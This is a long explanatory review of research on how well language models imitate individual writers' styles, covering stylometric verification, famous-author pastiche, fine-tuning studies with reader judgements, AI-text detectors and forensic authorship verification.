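Jemama and Kumar (2025) report the most favourable results in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*. They tested five openly available models on student essays, with 1,000 essays for each model and method. In the first condition, the model received only statistics about an author's writing, such as punctuation ratios and common word pairs. In the second, it received the longest paragraph of an essay and was explicitly told to write about something else. In the third, it received the two longest paragraphs. In the fourth, it received the first half of the essay and had to continue it. The table shows how often their verification method attributed the result to the essay's author.

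| What the model received | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 3.3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistics only | 4.2% | 6.9% | 6% | 3.1% | 5.3% |
| One paragraph | 67.6% | 78.2% | 74% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Two paragraphs | 98.8% | 95% | 91% | 96.6% | 100% |
| First half, to continue | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 96.9% | 99% |

Continuation beats a list of statistics by a huge margin and one paragraph by a fair amount. It is only slightly better than two paragraphs, and for one of the Qwen models it is slightly worse.

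Mixtral 8x7B scored almost perfectly at imitating people, while the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.5% of the time. This gap is more likely due to differences between the tests than to Mixtral being the better imitator.

To build their verification method, Jemama and Kumar made same-author pairs by matching the first 500 words of each essay with its last 500. Different-author pairs came from different essays. As a result, same-author pairs were nearly always about one subject, and different-author pairs were nearly always about two. The method stores the distances for both kinds of pair, which cluster around 0.25 for the same author and 0.65 for different authors, and classifies a new pair by which set it fits better. It was right 97.5% of the time on held-out essays, but a method that recognised only the subject could also do very well on that test.

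The distances, which are meant to show shared style, also reflect subject matter. They combine counts of short letter sequences with the output of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a network that turns a text into numbers representing its meaning. Gupta and Ishihara used the same network to measure whether two reviews were about similar things.

This matters most when a model continues a text, because the second half of an essay about the causes of the First World War will use many of the same names and technical terms as the first, whoever writes it. In an experiment in Wang's survey, a verification method had an AUC of 0.79 when the different-author pairs came from anywhere on Reddit. The AUC fell to 0.58, not far above guessing, when the pairs came from the same conversation and so shared a topic. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) points out that even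 deliberate attempts to separate topics can fail, because supposedly different topics often overlap.

The one-paragraph result is harder to dismiss. Although the models had instructions to change the subject, 68 to 95% of their essays still passed, compared with 3 to 7% when they had only statistics to work from. The paragraph must have helped, and it could have done so by showing them the writer's style. But a model told to avoid one subject may choose a related one, and Jemama and Kumar didn't check for copied phrases, which mattered so much in the Amazon study.

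Their own measurements show that the imitations were more predictable than the originals. They used GPT-2 to calculate each text's perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. Human essays averaged 29.5, while the models' essays averaged about 16. Around 90% of the machine-written essays had a perplexity below 20, compared with about 15% of the human ones. The essays Llama 4 Scout wrote from two paragraphs passed verification 98.8% of the time, but their average perplexity was only 15.2. If the essays had matched the original writers' choice of words, they should have been about as hard to predict as the originals.

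A fairer test of continuation would hold the content fixed and vary only whether the model sees the author's opening. One of the follow-up experiments by Wang and colleagues comes close. The models already had five samples and a summary of what to write. The researchers then added the real opening of the text, up to 50 words, and judged only what the model wrote after it:

| | News | Email | Reddit | Blogs |
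| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attributed to the target, without opening | 89.7% | 69.3% | 35.4% | 43.9% |
| Attributed to the target, with opening | 87.7% | 60.5% | 36.8% | 38.7% |
| Labelled human, without opening | 8.5% | 36.8% | 10.9% | 9.0% |
| Labelled human, with opening | 15.5% | 46.5% | 22.1% | 21.7% |

The opening made the texts score as more human on GPTZero in every domain, but it made them easier to trace to the right person only on Reddit, where attribution improved by little more than a point. This suggests that much of the apparent advantage of continuation comes from content, and that the rest may be a general shift away from the assistant's usual prose.

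Fifty words is much less than half an essay, however, and a longer opening might give a model more of an individual's habits to continue. Both studies also instructed the models, most of them chat assistants, to continue the text. For ordinary writers, the most useful test of the simulator account would give a base model several pages by one person and compare its continuation with another person's writing on the same subject.

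## Imitating Hemingway, Shelley, Whitman and other famous writers

A chatbot needs writing samples before it can try to imitate an ordinary blogger, but it may need only the name to imitate Ernest Hemingway. Any large model has very probably trained on long stretches of his prose, and on decades of criticism, study guides and parodies. Gupta and Ishihara point out that so much public text may make famous writers' styles easier to learn than other people's. If models can write as distinct individuals at all, they should be able to write as famous authors.

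A writer's fame also complicates the test. Models can recite some of what they have read, so an imitation of Walt Whitman may include lines he wrote. In *The Chatbot and the Canon*, D'Souza and Mimno studied which poets ChatGPT had memorised.

A name is also a less direct cue than a sample. In ordinary text, the words "in the style of Hemingway" rarely introduce anything by Hemingway. They introduce parodies and classroom exercises. A perfect predictor of text would take this into account:

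P(text | "in the style of Hemingway") = p × P(text | Hemingway) + (1 − p) × P(text | his imitators)

Here p is the chance that the phrase introduces Hemingway's real prose. If p is small, a model that could reproduce his style perfectly would still mostly write like his imitators. Post-training may teach an assistant to follow the request more literally, but a poor pastiche doesn't by itself refute the simulator account.

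### Short sentences and common words

Suppose two people try to imitate a novelist's habit of joining plain statements with "and". The first writes, "The old man was tired and it was dark. He had the line and the line was good." The second writes, "Darkness swallowed the tired old man. His hands gripped the line. Salt stung each cut. He endured."

The second version looks terser, with sentences averaging about four words instead of nine. But the first uses "was" three times and "and" twice in 18 words, while the second uses neither in 17. Someone counting common words would put the first much closer to the novelist.

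Archaic words have even less effect. An imitator of Mary Shelley who uses "ere" or "thither" five times per 1,000 words changes only half a percent of the text. Neither word is likely to be among the 150 most common words that Burrows counted, so his Delta would hardly change.

### Forty-five stories by GPT-4o

In *Beyond the surface* (2025), Mikros compared imitations of Hemingway and Shelley with one book by each, *The Old Man and the Sea* and *Frankenstein*. Mikros identified nine themes common to both books, such as isolation and the harm ambition causes, using a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote a story on each theme under five conditions, 45 stories in all. Nine were in its own style, as a baseline. For 18 imitations, the prompt gave only Hemingway's or Shelley's name. For the other 18, the prompt named no author and instead contained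 a 15,000-word excerpt from the relevant book and a list of things to study, such as rhythm and dialogue.

The simplest measurements already show a mixed result:

| Text | Words per sentence | Letters per word | Different words per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, own style | 15.0 | 4.72 | 440 |
| Hemingway, name only | 13.5 | 4.49 | 478 |
| Hemingway, excerpt only | 13.0 | 4.29 | 427 |
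| *The Old Man and the Sea* | 14.2 | 3.84 | 346 |
| Shelley, name only | 17.7 | 4.71 | 456 |
| Shelley, excerpt only | 19.8 | 4.53 | 386 |
| *Frankenstein* | 41.5 | 4.42 | 443 |

Hemingway's famously short sentences are less than one word shorter, on average, than GPT-4o's usual ones. The sentences in the imitations were slightly shorter than his, though with nine stories in each condition this could be chance. The novella's short words and small vocabulary distinguish it more clearly. Given only Hemingway's name, GPT-4o shortened its words by about a quarter of the amount needed to match his, and its vocabulary became more varied instead of much less varied. For Shelley, it lengthened its sentences by only a tenth of the required amount.

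The excerpts helped with some features. They moved GPT-4o's word length about halfway to Hemingway's and nearly two-thirds of the way to Shelley's. But they made the Shelley imitations much more repetitive than *Frankenstein*, even though GPT-4o's own style was about as varied as the novel.

For the main comparison, Mikros used the 1,000 most frequent words and a variant of Delta called Cosine Delta. It starts from the same z-scores but measures the angle between two texts' lists of scores:

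distance(A, B) = 1 − Σ zᵢ(A) zᵢ(B) / √(Σ zᵢ(A)² × Σ zᵢ(B)²)

Cosine Delta ignores how strong a style is. If an author's z-scores for three words are 1.0, −0.5 and 0.5, an imitation that doubles them to 2.0, −1.0 and 1.0 has a Cosine Delta of 0 from the author, while ordinary Delta gives 0.67. An imitation that halves them also has a Cosine Delta of 0. So a Cosine Delta above 0 must mean that the imitation differs from the author in its pattern of common words, and not only in how strong that pattern is.

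Each set of imitations formed a group separate from the book it imitated. On a two-dimensional map of the distances, GPT-4o's own style fell between its imitations of Hemingway and Shelley. The model had evidently moved away from its default style in a different direction for each author, which we wouldn't expect if it could write in only one voice. The excerpts brought the imitations somewhat closer to the originals but didn't eliminate the difference.

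Mikros also cut the texts into 372 passages of about 500 words and trained classifiers to sort them into the two real authors and the five kinds of GPT-4o story. The classifiers were right 80 to 84% of the time, depending on the features. They labelled nearly all the real passages correctly, and since those make up just over half the total by a rough count, accuracy on the GPT-4o passages works out to only about 55 to 65%. The classifiers mostly confused one kind of GPT-4o text with another and seldom labelled an imitation as a real author's work.

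Mikros concludes that Hemingway was easier to imitate than Shelley, but the results are mixed. On the map of common words, the Shelley imitations came closer to their target than the Hemingway imitations did.

A bigger problem is that each author is represented by one book. A list of 1,000 words drawn from so few texts probably includes "fish" and "boat", which would help to identify *The Old Man and the Sea* whatever its style. There is also no second Hemingway novel to show how far apart two of his real books would be, so there is no same-author threshold. *Frankenstein* is also an awkward standard because Percy Shelley edited his wife's manuscript. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) uses Delta to examine who most likely wrote the book.

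### Two poets and two presidents

*Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) tested more models on much shorter texts. GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 300 poems each as Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth, and 3,000 tweets each as Donald Trump and Barack Obama. The prompts gave only a name and a topic, as in an instruction to write a poem "exclusively in the style of" Whitman on a given keyword.

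Classifiers were then tested on separating the real texts from one model's imitations of the same person. Guessing would be right half the time. BERT, a neural network that takes the raw text as input, was right 90 to 97% of the time. A second classifier used only eight numbers for each text and was right 84 to 96% of the time. In all twelve comparisons, it beat a version that used word counts. Three of the eight numbers estimate how hard the text is to read, and a fourth is its perplexity according to GPT-2. The other four come from LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories. They are scores for emotional tone, confidence, analytical language and "authentic" writing (how personal and self-revealing the text is).

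Perplexity was the most useful number in seven of the twelve comparisons, and the reading-difficulty scores usually mattered least. The medians show what the models missed:

| | Perplexity, Whitman | Perplexity, Wordsworth | Authentic, Whitman | Authentic, Wordsworth | Tone, Trump | Tone, Obama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real texts | 82 | 111 | 60 | 26 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 62 | 88 | 81 | 76 | 97 |
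| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69 | 100 | 84 | 78 | 3 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83 | 111 | 93 | 91 | 34 | 78 |

These figures include clear exceptions to Alsadhan's description of the imitations as uniformly more predictable and more positive than the originals. Claude's imitations of both poets matched the originals in median perplexity, and Gemini's imitation of Trump was far more negative than the original.

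BERT still picked out Claude's poems about 97% of the time, despite the matching median. Their perplexity also varied much less from poem to poem than the real poets' did. Claude used a small vocabulary, too. Its 300 Whitman poems contain about 3,300 different words, compared with 7,400 in a similar amount of real Whitman, as calculated from Alsadhan's vocabulary figures.

The classifiers only had to tell human from machine writing, so their success doesn't show that the models failed to distinguish one writer from another. The table gives better evidence on this question. Whitman's poems score 34 points higher than Wordsworth's for self-revealing language, but all three models made both poets confiding, and each model's imitations of the two differ by at most 7 points. In perplexity, Gemini's and Claude's imitations of the two poets differ about as much as the real poems do, while GPT-4o's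 barely differ.

With the politicians, the models did the reverse and added a contrast that typical real tweets don't show. The typical real tweet scores 20 for tone for both men, most likely because LIWC gives that score to text with no emotional words. Gemini wrote angry tweets for Trump and cheerful ones for Obama. Trump's real tweets vary widely in tone, and the published spread implies that at least a quarter score above 78, which is very positive, while at least three-quarters of Gemini's Trump tweets score below 23.

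Subject matter may explain some of this. The models wrote only about economics and healthcare, and it isn't clear that the real tweets kept to those topics. Staff also wrote much of what appeared on Obama's account, so those tweets hardly represent one person's style.

### Proust takes the bus

*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) controlled the content more tightly. It gave GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash 96 versions of one story about a bus journey across Paris. Each model rewrote every version three times, once in the style of each of Marcel Proust, Louis-Ferdinand Céline and Marguerite Yourcenar, for a total of 864 imitations. The prompt named the author and a particular novel.

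The researchers trained two classifiers on real passages from the three novels. One used sequences of three to five characters, which pick up spelling, word endings and favourite words. The other used only the frequencies of function words.

| Texts attributed to the right author | Character sequences | Function words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real passages | 97% | 83% |
| All imitations | 66% | 53% |
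| GPT-4o's Proust | 49% | 26% |
| GPT-4o's Céline | 54% | 39% |
| GPT-4o's Yourcenar | 65% | 85% |

Guessing would be right a third of the time. The imitations did better than that, so they carried a real trace of their targets, even though all were about the same bus. Their margin over guessing was about half that of the real passages on character sequences and about two-fifths on function words.

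A classifier using function words identified GPT-4o's Proust imitations less often than guessing would, but identified its Yourcenar imitations more often than the average real passage. GPT-4o is unlikely to have mastered one novelist and learned nothing about another. Yourcenar's prose is the most balanced of the three, so a classifier choosing among only three authors may well assign any fairly neutral literary French to her. Her high score would then reflect GPT-4o's default style. Some support comes from the character-based classifier, which assigned 107 of the 288 Proust imitations to Yourcenar and only 8 to Céline.

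### Caricature or faint copy

A caricature exaggerates a few well-known traits and neglects the rest. Gemini's imitation of Trump fits that description, and so does an imitation Wordsworth who reveals himself in nearly every poem. *Authorial Mimicry by Large Language Models*, a 2024 conference poster, similarly reports that models remix familiar themes in a generic, clichéd style.

The models seem to exaggerate an author's mood and subject matter, which a prompt can easily call up, but to change their own ordinary sentences too little. GPT-4o's imitation of Shelley had sentences less than half as long as Shelley's, and its imitation of Hemingway used words longer than Hemingway's. A caricature would have had even longer sentences than Shelley's and even shorter words than Hemingway's. The distinction isn't perfectly clean, because Shelley's long sentences are also a well-known trait, and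 GPT-4o didn't exaggerate them.

The evidence is also thin. Together, the three main experiments cover nine writers, five of them represented by one book each, and five models, all released in 2024. None of the experiments checked the imitations for copied phrases, although copying explained much of Gemini's apparent success with Amazon reviewers.

### Mark Twain and the noise around a name

Gabi Kirilloff and Claudia Carroll led a larger literary test at Washington University in St. Louis and published it with colleagues in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2025. According to WashU's *ChatGPT struggles to imitate famous authors — unless it's Mark Twain*, the team asked ChatGPT for original works in the styles of ten nineteenth-century authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens, Bram Stoker and the African American novelists Pauline Hopkins and Sutton Griggs. They trained classifiers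 on 207 features, such as sentence length and word frequency. Across more than 40,000 texts, the best classifier distinguished real texts from imitations with 99% accuracy.

Twain was the exception. The classifier mistook ChatGPT's imitations of Twain for his own writing far more often than its imitations of any other author. Kirilloff and Carroll suggest this is because most of the online language associated with Twain is by Twain, whereas Austen and Dickens have inspired a great deal of fan fiction, reviews and retellings. On this "noise theory", asking for Austen produces a blend of Austen and everyone who has written about or after her, so more text connected with an author could make the imitation worse.

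This would be an unusual blended voice, formed around one name instead of across all writers. The formula for "in the style of" would also predict it. But the theory explains only one exception, after the fact, and doesn't fit the other authors on the list well. Hopkins and Griggs have surely inspired far less fan fiction than Twain, yet ChatGPT didn't imitate them unusually well. The theory might still be right if a model needs both a lot of an author's own writing and little noise.

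One way to avoid the noise is to replace the author's name with a new label. In *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*, Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write in the style of Dickens, Austen, Twain or another novelist when given a single token, and the resulting sentences reflected the novelists' distinctive patterns. The new label has none of a famous name's associations, but the training also gives the model more practice at each novelist's prose, so either could explain a better imitation.

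## Training a model on one novelist's books

A novelist's complete works can run to more than a million words, but a prompt usually includes only a few pages of them. Fine-tuning can use all the books. It also changes the model's weights, so it may weaken the default voice that remains when someone only asks an assistant to write like Hemingway.

### A model of Daniel Dennett

In an early test, described in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher best known for his writing on consciousness. For each of ten questions, participants saw five answers, one by Dennett and four by the model, and had to pick his.

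Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers expected experts on Dennett's work to reach 80%, but the 25 experts managed only 51%. They would get this score if they recognised his answer 39% of the time and guessed otherwise:

0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2 = 0.51

On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while 98 ordinary participants scored close to chance in a similar test.

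The test mixes style with opinion, since an expert will probably consider whether Dennett would hold a view before considering how he would phrase it. But it included the real author among the choices, which a much larger experiment on novelists did not.

### Fifty authors and 28 rival imitators

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025, revised 2026) compared language models with human writers at imitating 50 authors, who ranged from Virginia Woolf and Hemingway to Han Kang and Sally Rooney. Nearly all of the 28 human writers came from American MFA (Master of Fine Arts) programmes in creative writing, such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop.

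For each author, three of the writers each wrote a passage of up to 450 words. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. Their instructions contained 20 excerpts from the author's works, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a real passage, from which they had to write a new version in that style. One summary was of a scene by Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie in which a Nigerian woman who has drunk some white wine talks frankly about race at a dinner party. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, and each wrote one passage per author.

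The fine-tuning experiment covered only 30 of the authors, all living. It used only GPT-4o because the other two models didn't offer fine-tuning at the time. The researchers bought the authors' books as e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to write passages from such summaries, leaving out the passage used in the test. Each copy wrote one test passage, which was compared with the same three human imitations as before.

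The 28 writers also served as judges, though never of their own work, alongside 516 general readers with college degrees. Three writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair without knowing which passage was by a machine. When judging quality, they saw only the two imitations. When judging fidelity to the author's style, they also saw the author's real passage and chose the imitation that was closer to it in style and voice. They made 10,920 judgements altogether.

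### What the odds ratios mean

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. Here it compares the odds of a reader choosing the AI passage with the odds of a reader choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, then:

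odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

An odds ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, and a higher ratio means they favoured the AI. Because the ratios are squared, they make the preferences look stronger than they were. An odds ratio of 8.16, for example, means that readers chose the AI passage 74% of the time. The table gives all the results as percentages, with the odds ratios in brackets.

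| AI passage preferred for | Trained readers, prompting | Trained readers, fine-tuning | General readers, prompting | General readers, fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity to the author's style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |
| Quality of writing | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained readers' preferences. They judged the human imitation closer to the author's style in 71% of comparisons with a prompted model. When the model was fine-tuned, they judged the AI's imitation closer in 74% of comparisons. They also preferred the fine-tuned model's writing for quality, but by a much smaller margin (95% confidence interval 52% to 63%, compared with 68% to 79% for style).

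A companion paper by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, gives different percentages for the same trained readers. They preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI was only prompted, and AI writing in 62% after it was fine-tuned. The percentages probably differ because the companion paper counts each pair once, by majority vote. If three readers each independently favour the human passage 73% of the time, the majority will favour it in about 82% of pairs. If each favours the AI passage 58% of the time, the majority will favour it in about 62%.

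The general readers' results are weaker evidence about style. With prompting, these readers split almost evenly on fidelity, but they barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.10, while the trained readers scored 0.58. Many general readers may have been unable to tell which passage was closer, so the even split may not mean that the models imitated as well as the human writers did. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also found that general readers mostly cited flow, organisation and clarity as their reasons, while trained readers were more likely to discuss narrative voice, imagery and syntax.

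Some passages show the difference clearly. At the end of Ottessa Moshfegh's *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*, the narrator watches footage of a woman falling from the World Trade Center. Gemini, given only the prompt, called the image "a haunting reminder of the fragility of life". The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote, "I wasn't hurt. I didn't feel sad," which is much closer to Moshfegh's numb narrator. When imitating Tony Tulathimutte, whose fiction is often obscene, GPT-4o was polite with prompting alone but suitably crude after fine-tuning.

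### Detectors and clichés

The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones.

The 3% rate means that Pangram caught one of the 30 fine-tuned passages. With so few passages, the true rate could be as high as 17%, which would still be a large drop. The researchers also regenerated the rare passages that copied the original or left out part of the summary, and had the ordinary GPT-4o correct grammar and logical slips in the rest. This editing is unlikely to explain why Pangram caught so few, because the ordinary GPT-4o would tend to add its own phrasing, but it does mean that readers didn't see all of the fine-tuned models' mistakes.

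Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that readers' preferences reversed because fine-tuning removed clichés and other quirks that make AI writing recognizable. As evidence, they report that before fine-tuning, a passage's AI-detection score strongly predicted whether trained readers chose it. When they judged fidelity, the odds of choosing a passage were 6.3 times lower at a score of 1 than at a score of 0.

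This result adds less than it seems to, because Pangram scored nearly all the human passages at about 0 and nearly all the prompted AI passages at about 1. The score is therefore little more than a label for who wrote the passage. The odds ratio for AI against human passages was 0.16, and its inverse, 6.25, is almost the same as the earlier figure. Both figures measure the same thing, trained readers' dislike of the prompted AI passages.

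Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés in each passage, and two of the researchers checked the lists by hand. The density of clichés accounted for 16% of the link between detection scores and trained readers' choices before fine-tuning, and for almost none of it afterwards. The three stylistic features the researchers examined, including cliché density, together accounted for 25% of the link, which leaves about three-quarters of it unexplained.

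### Results by author

Of the 30 fine-tuned models, 29 beat the human imitators more than half the time on fidelity, with a median win rate of 83%, and 28 did so on quality, with a median of 67%. For 26 authors on fidelity and 21 on quality, the lead was too large to plausibly be due to which readers happened to take part. Because the models won for so many authors, a few lucky passages can't explain the overall result.

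These figures mostly reflect the taste of general readers, though, because only 9 of the 72 fidelity judgements pooled for each author came from trained readers. Each author's result also depends on a single AI passage, so a low score might mean that the model imitates that author poorly or that it wrote one weak passage.

The researchers also compared each fine-tuned model's result with the prompted models' results for the same author. With fine-tuning, the AI's share of fidelity judgements rose by a median of 34 percentage points, though the change for individual authors ranged from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 67. Its share of quality judgements rose by a median of 13 points. Some of the difference may come from the choice of model, because the prompted passages came from three models, while the fine-tuned models were all versions of GPT-4o.

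How much an author had written made no clear difference to how well models imitated them. The Decoder's *AI models can mimic famous authors' writing styles using just two books* reports that models imitated Tulathimutte from two books as well as they imitated Haruki Murakami from 22.

This result is surprising if fine-tuning teaches a style from scratch, but the difference in training text was smaller than the numbers of books suggest. The researchers trained GPT-4o three times on most authors' books, but only once on those of four prolific authors, including Murakami. The model therefore processed the equivalent of six books for Tulathimutte and 22 for Murakami, a ratio of less than four to one. With 30 authors and one passage each, the study could also easily miss a modest benefit from extra text, because a correlation would have to be above about 0.36 to be distinguishable from chance.

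Fine-tuning was cheap because small collections were enough. The median cost per author was $81, including $3 to generate 100,000 words, the length of a novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that the writers in their study would charge $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. They acknowledge that the $81 covers only raw text, which would need a lot of human work to become a publishable novel. Dhillon nevertheless calls the copying of a writer's voice "easy to scale" in *When AI learns authors voice even experts prefer it*, from the University of Michigan School of Information.

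### Beating another imitator

Readers chose between imitations of Moshfegh by a fine-tuned model and by a graduate of a writing programme, never between an imitation and Moshfegh's own writing. The model's 74% win rate means that other graduates usually judged its imitation to be closer to Moshfegh. Both imitations could still be too unlike Moshfegh's writing to pass a same-author test.

Good writers also aren't necessarily good mimics. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who describes "find your voice" as the motto of American writing programmes since the 1960s. Students who follow that advice spend years practising nearly the opposite of imitating another author. Even Martin Gardner, a devoted admirer of Baum, failed to reproduce Baum's use of common words in *Visitors from Oz*.

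The study could have tested this by adding a second real passage by each author to the comparisons. If readers had chosen it over the AI passage 95% of the time, the imitation would still have been easy to tell from the author's own writing. A rate near 50% would have been remarkable. The Dennett experiment included a similar comparison, and the experts beat chance by a wide margin.

The passages were also only about 450 words long. A writer who used "upon" as often as Hamilton did would use it once or twice in that space, so many of the habits that stylometry relies on would hardly show. A short passage also gives a model little time to drift back to its own style. Sustaining a voice through a longer work is harder than producing it in an excerpt. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that any longer work has to sustain the same voice that an excerpt shows, but they also say that the models couldn't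 yet keep a long narrative coherent.

The detailed summaries fixed the content for both sides, so a model couldn't win by choosing a subject typical of the author, as some imitations of famous writers may have done. But the summaries also seem to have passed on some of the author's words. In *The Underground Railroad*, Colson Whitehead writes that America's foundations are "murder, theft, and cruelty". The same phrase appears in the fine-tuned model's passage and in one of the human imitations, most likely because it was in the summary. A reader comparing the imitations with Whitehead's original might well prefer whichever kept more of his wording. The researchers checked for copying, however, and found little overlap between the AI passages and the originals on a standard measure of words shared in the same order.

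Readers judged the passages' fidelity without Delta or a style embedding. Trained readers notice things these methods miss, such as whether a joke is the kind Junot Díaz would make, but they are unlikely to notice that he uses "but" slightly more often than the imitation does. The passages might do better or worse on a same-author test than they did with readers.

All three models date from 2024, and the 2026 revision still relies on them. As later support, it cites a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 participants preferred AI passages to human ones, and a *New Yorker* article in which accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing. Both fit the original result, but neither compares prompting and fine-tuning in a current model. Newer assistants might need fine-tuning less, although most of the models that Gupta and Ishihara prompted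 in January 2026 still imitated Amazon reviewers poorly.

### Released or newly taught

GPT-4o's pretraining data probably included much of these authors' work. Pretraining may have captured their styles, with fine-tuning only making the model use what it had already learned. That would fit the third possibility set out earlier, that a model has learned how individuals write but has a default voice. Alternatively, pretraining may have captured each author's style only vaguely, and fine-tuning may have taught it anew. That would be compatible with pretraining having learned only a blend.

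The failure of prompting gives some support to the first reading. The prompted models already had 20 excerpts and a written description of the style, so they didn't lack examples. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a similar prompt for shorter tasks, such as paraphrasing tweets in an author's voice, and found that results were best with five excerpts and didn't improve with more, up to 20. If a lack of information about the author were limiting the results, more excerpts should have helped. But the paper also suggests that long prompts may exceed what the model can handle well. In that case, fine-tuning might succeed because it is a better way of learning from a lot of text, even if the model knew nothing about the author beforehand.

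The best evidence that fine-tuning can release stored knowledge comes from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), a study of memorised text. In it, models fine-tuned only on Murakami's novels began to reproduce long stretches of books by more than 30 other authors. Those books weren't in the fine-tuning data, so the words must have come from pretraining. The effect appeared in GPT-4o and in two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had far less effect, so the result depends on what the model is fine-tuned on.

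Liu and colleagues also compared three stages of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They measured how much of a book the model's outputs covered, counting matches of at least five words in a row. The base model's outputs covered up to 92%. After post-training, coverage fell to between 10 and 25%, and fine-tuning that version on Murakami raised it to between 50 and 80%. Post-training had evidently suppressed the text without erasing it. Short matches inflate these percentages. Across the main experiments, most of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten, though the base model also produced a run of 2,680 words.

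The study shows that post-training can hide detailed knowledge of individual books and that fine-tuning can bring it back. This makes it plausible that the same happens with style, but the study doesn't test style, and a model that can recall a book can't necessarily describe something new the way its author would.

It also raises a doubt about the reader experiment. The summaries described real passages from published books, which GPT-4o may have partly memorised. Chakrabarty and colleagues kept each test passage out of the fine-tuning data and rejected outputs that copied it word for word. A loose reproduction, with the same order of images and similar turns of phrase, could have passed both precautions and would have looked very faithful to a reader holding the original. The human imitators did not have this advantage unless they knew the book well.

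However, fine-tuning gave the model plenty of text to learn from. Two books cut into passages of this size give a few hundred examples, and the model saw each one three times. The small models that Stropkay and colleagues trained from scratch could tell novelists apart after about 640,000 tokens each. A pretrained model has already learned English and how fiction works, so two books may be enough for it to learn the author's own habits. The lack of a link between the amount of text and success therefore doesn't count strongly against the second reading.

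A third explanation assumes the model learned even less about the author. Fine-tuning on any good novelist might remove the assistant's politeness and clichés, and trained readers might prefer the result mainly because it no longer sounds like a chatbot. This could explain much of the change in quality. It is less convincing for fidelity, where the advantage was larger, and it doesn't easily explain why the passages for Díaz picked up his mixture of Spanish, slang and self-mockery. Still, the study didn't test a model fine-tuned on one author by having it imitate another.

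The most useful next experiment would be to test whether a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on Murakami also becomes much better at imitating another novelist, such as Margaret Atwood. If it does, its knowledge of Atwood's style must have come from pretraining or from the prompt, and a prompt with only her name would separate those two sources. If the copy improves only at imitating Murakami, the fine-tuning probably taught it his style. Researchers could also fine-tune a model on a capable writer who has never published anything. All 30 authors in the study are well known, so the results can't show whether two books would be enough to imitate a writer whose work was not in the model's pretraining data.

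## Telling an imitation from the real author

Readers in the fine-tuning experiment only had to choose the better of two imitations. Someone who receives a suspicious email from a relative, or an unpublished chapter under Murakami's name, has to decide whether it is genuine. Authorship verification is meant to establish whether the named person wrote the text, and AI-text detection whether a machine did.

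An imitation can fail either test or both. Martin Gardner's Oz novel fails verification because its common words don't match Baum's, but a detector should classify it as human. Most of the prompted Amazon reviews failed both tests, since they were too far from their targets' real reviews and a classifier could usually identify which of six models had written them. A text can also be partly the author's and partly a machine's, as when a woman has a chatbot polish her own email.

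Verification also differs from detection in that it requires some genuine writing by the named person. A detector can work without it because it responds to traits that machine-written texts share.

### Forged emails, messages and tweets

Forensic linguists dealt with imitations long before chatbots. After Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife, Debbie, on a cruise, he sent emails in her name to her family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, and he copied the habit. The linguists on the case could still tell his emails from hers, because he used semicolons for a different grammatical function than she did.

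Zeng and Nini recount this case in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), where they test whether a language model is a better forger. They used emails by 76 Enron employees, text and chat messages by 46 people, and tweets by 60 British users. For each genre, they picked one text by someone else, and GPT-4o rewrote it in the style of each person after seeing samples of that person's writing. Every imitation in a genre therefore had the same content, so none could look more genuine because of its subject.

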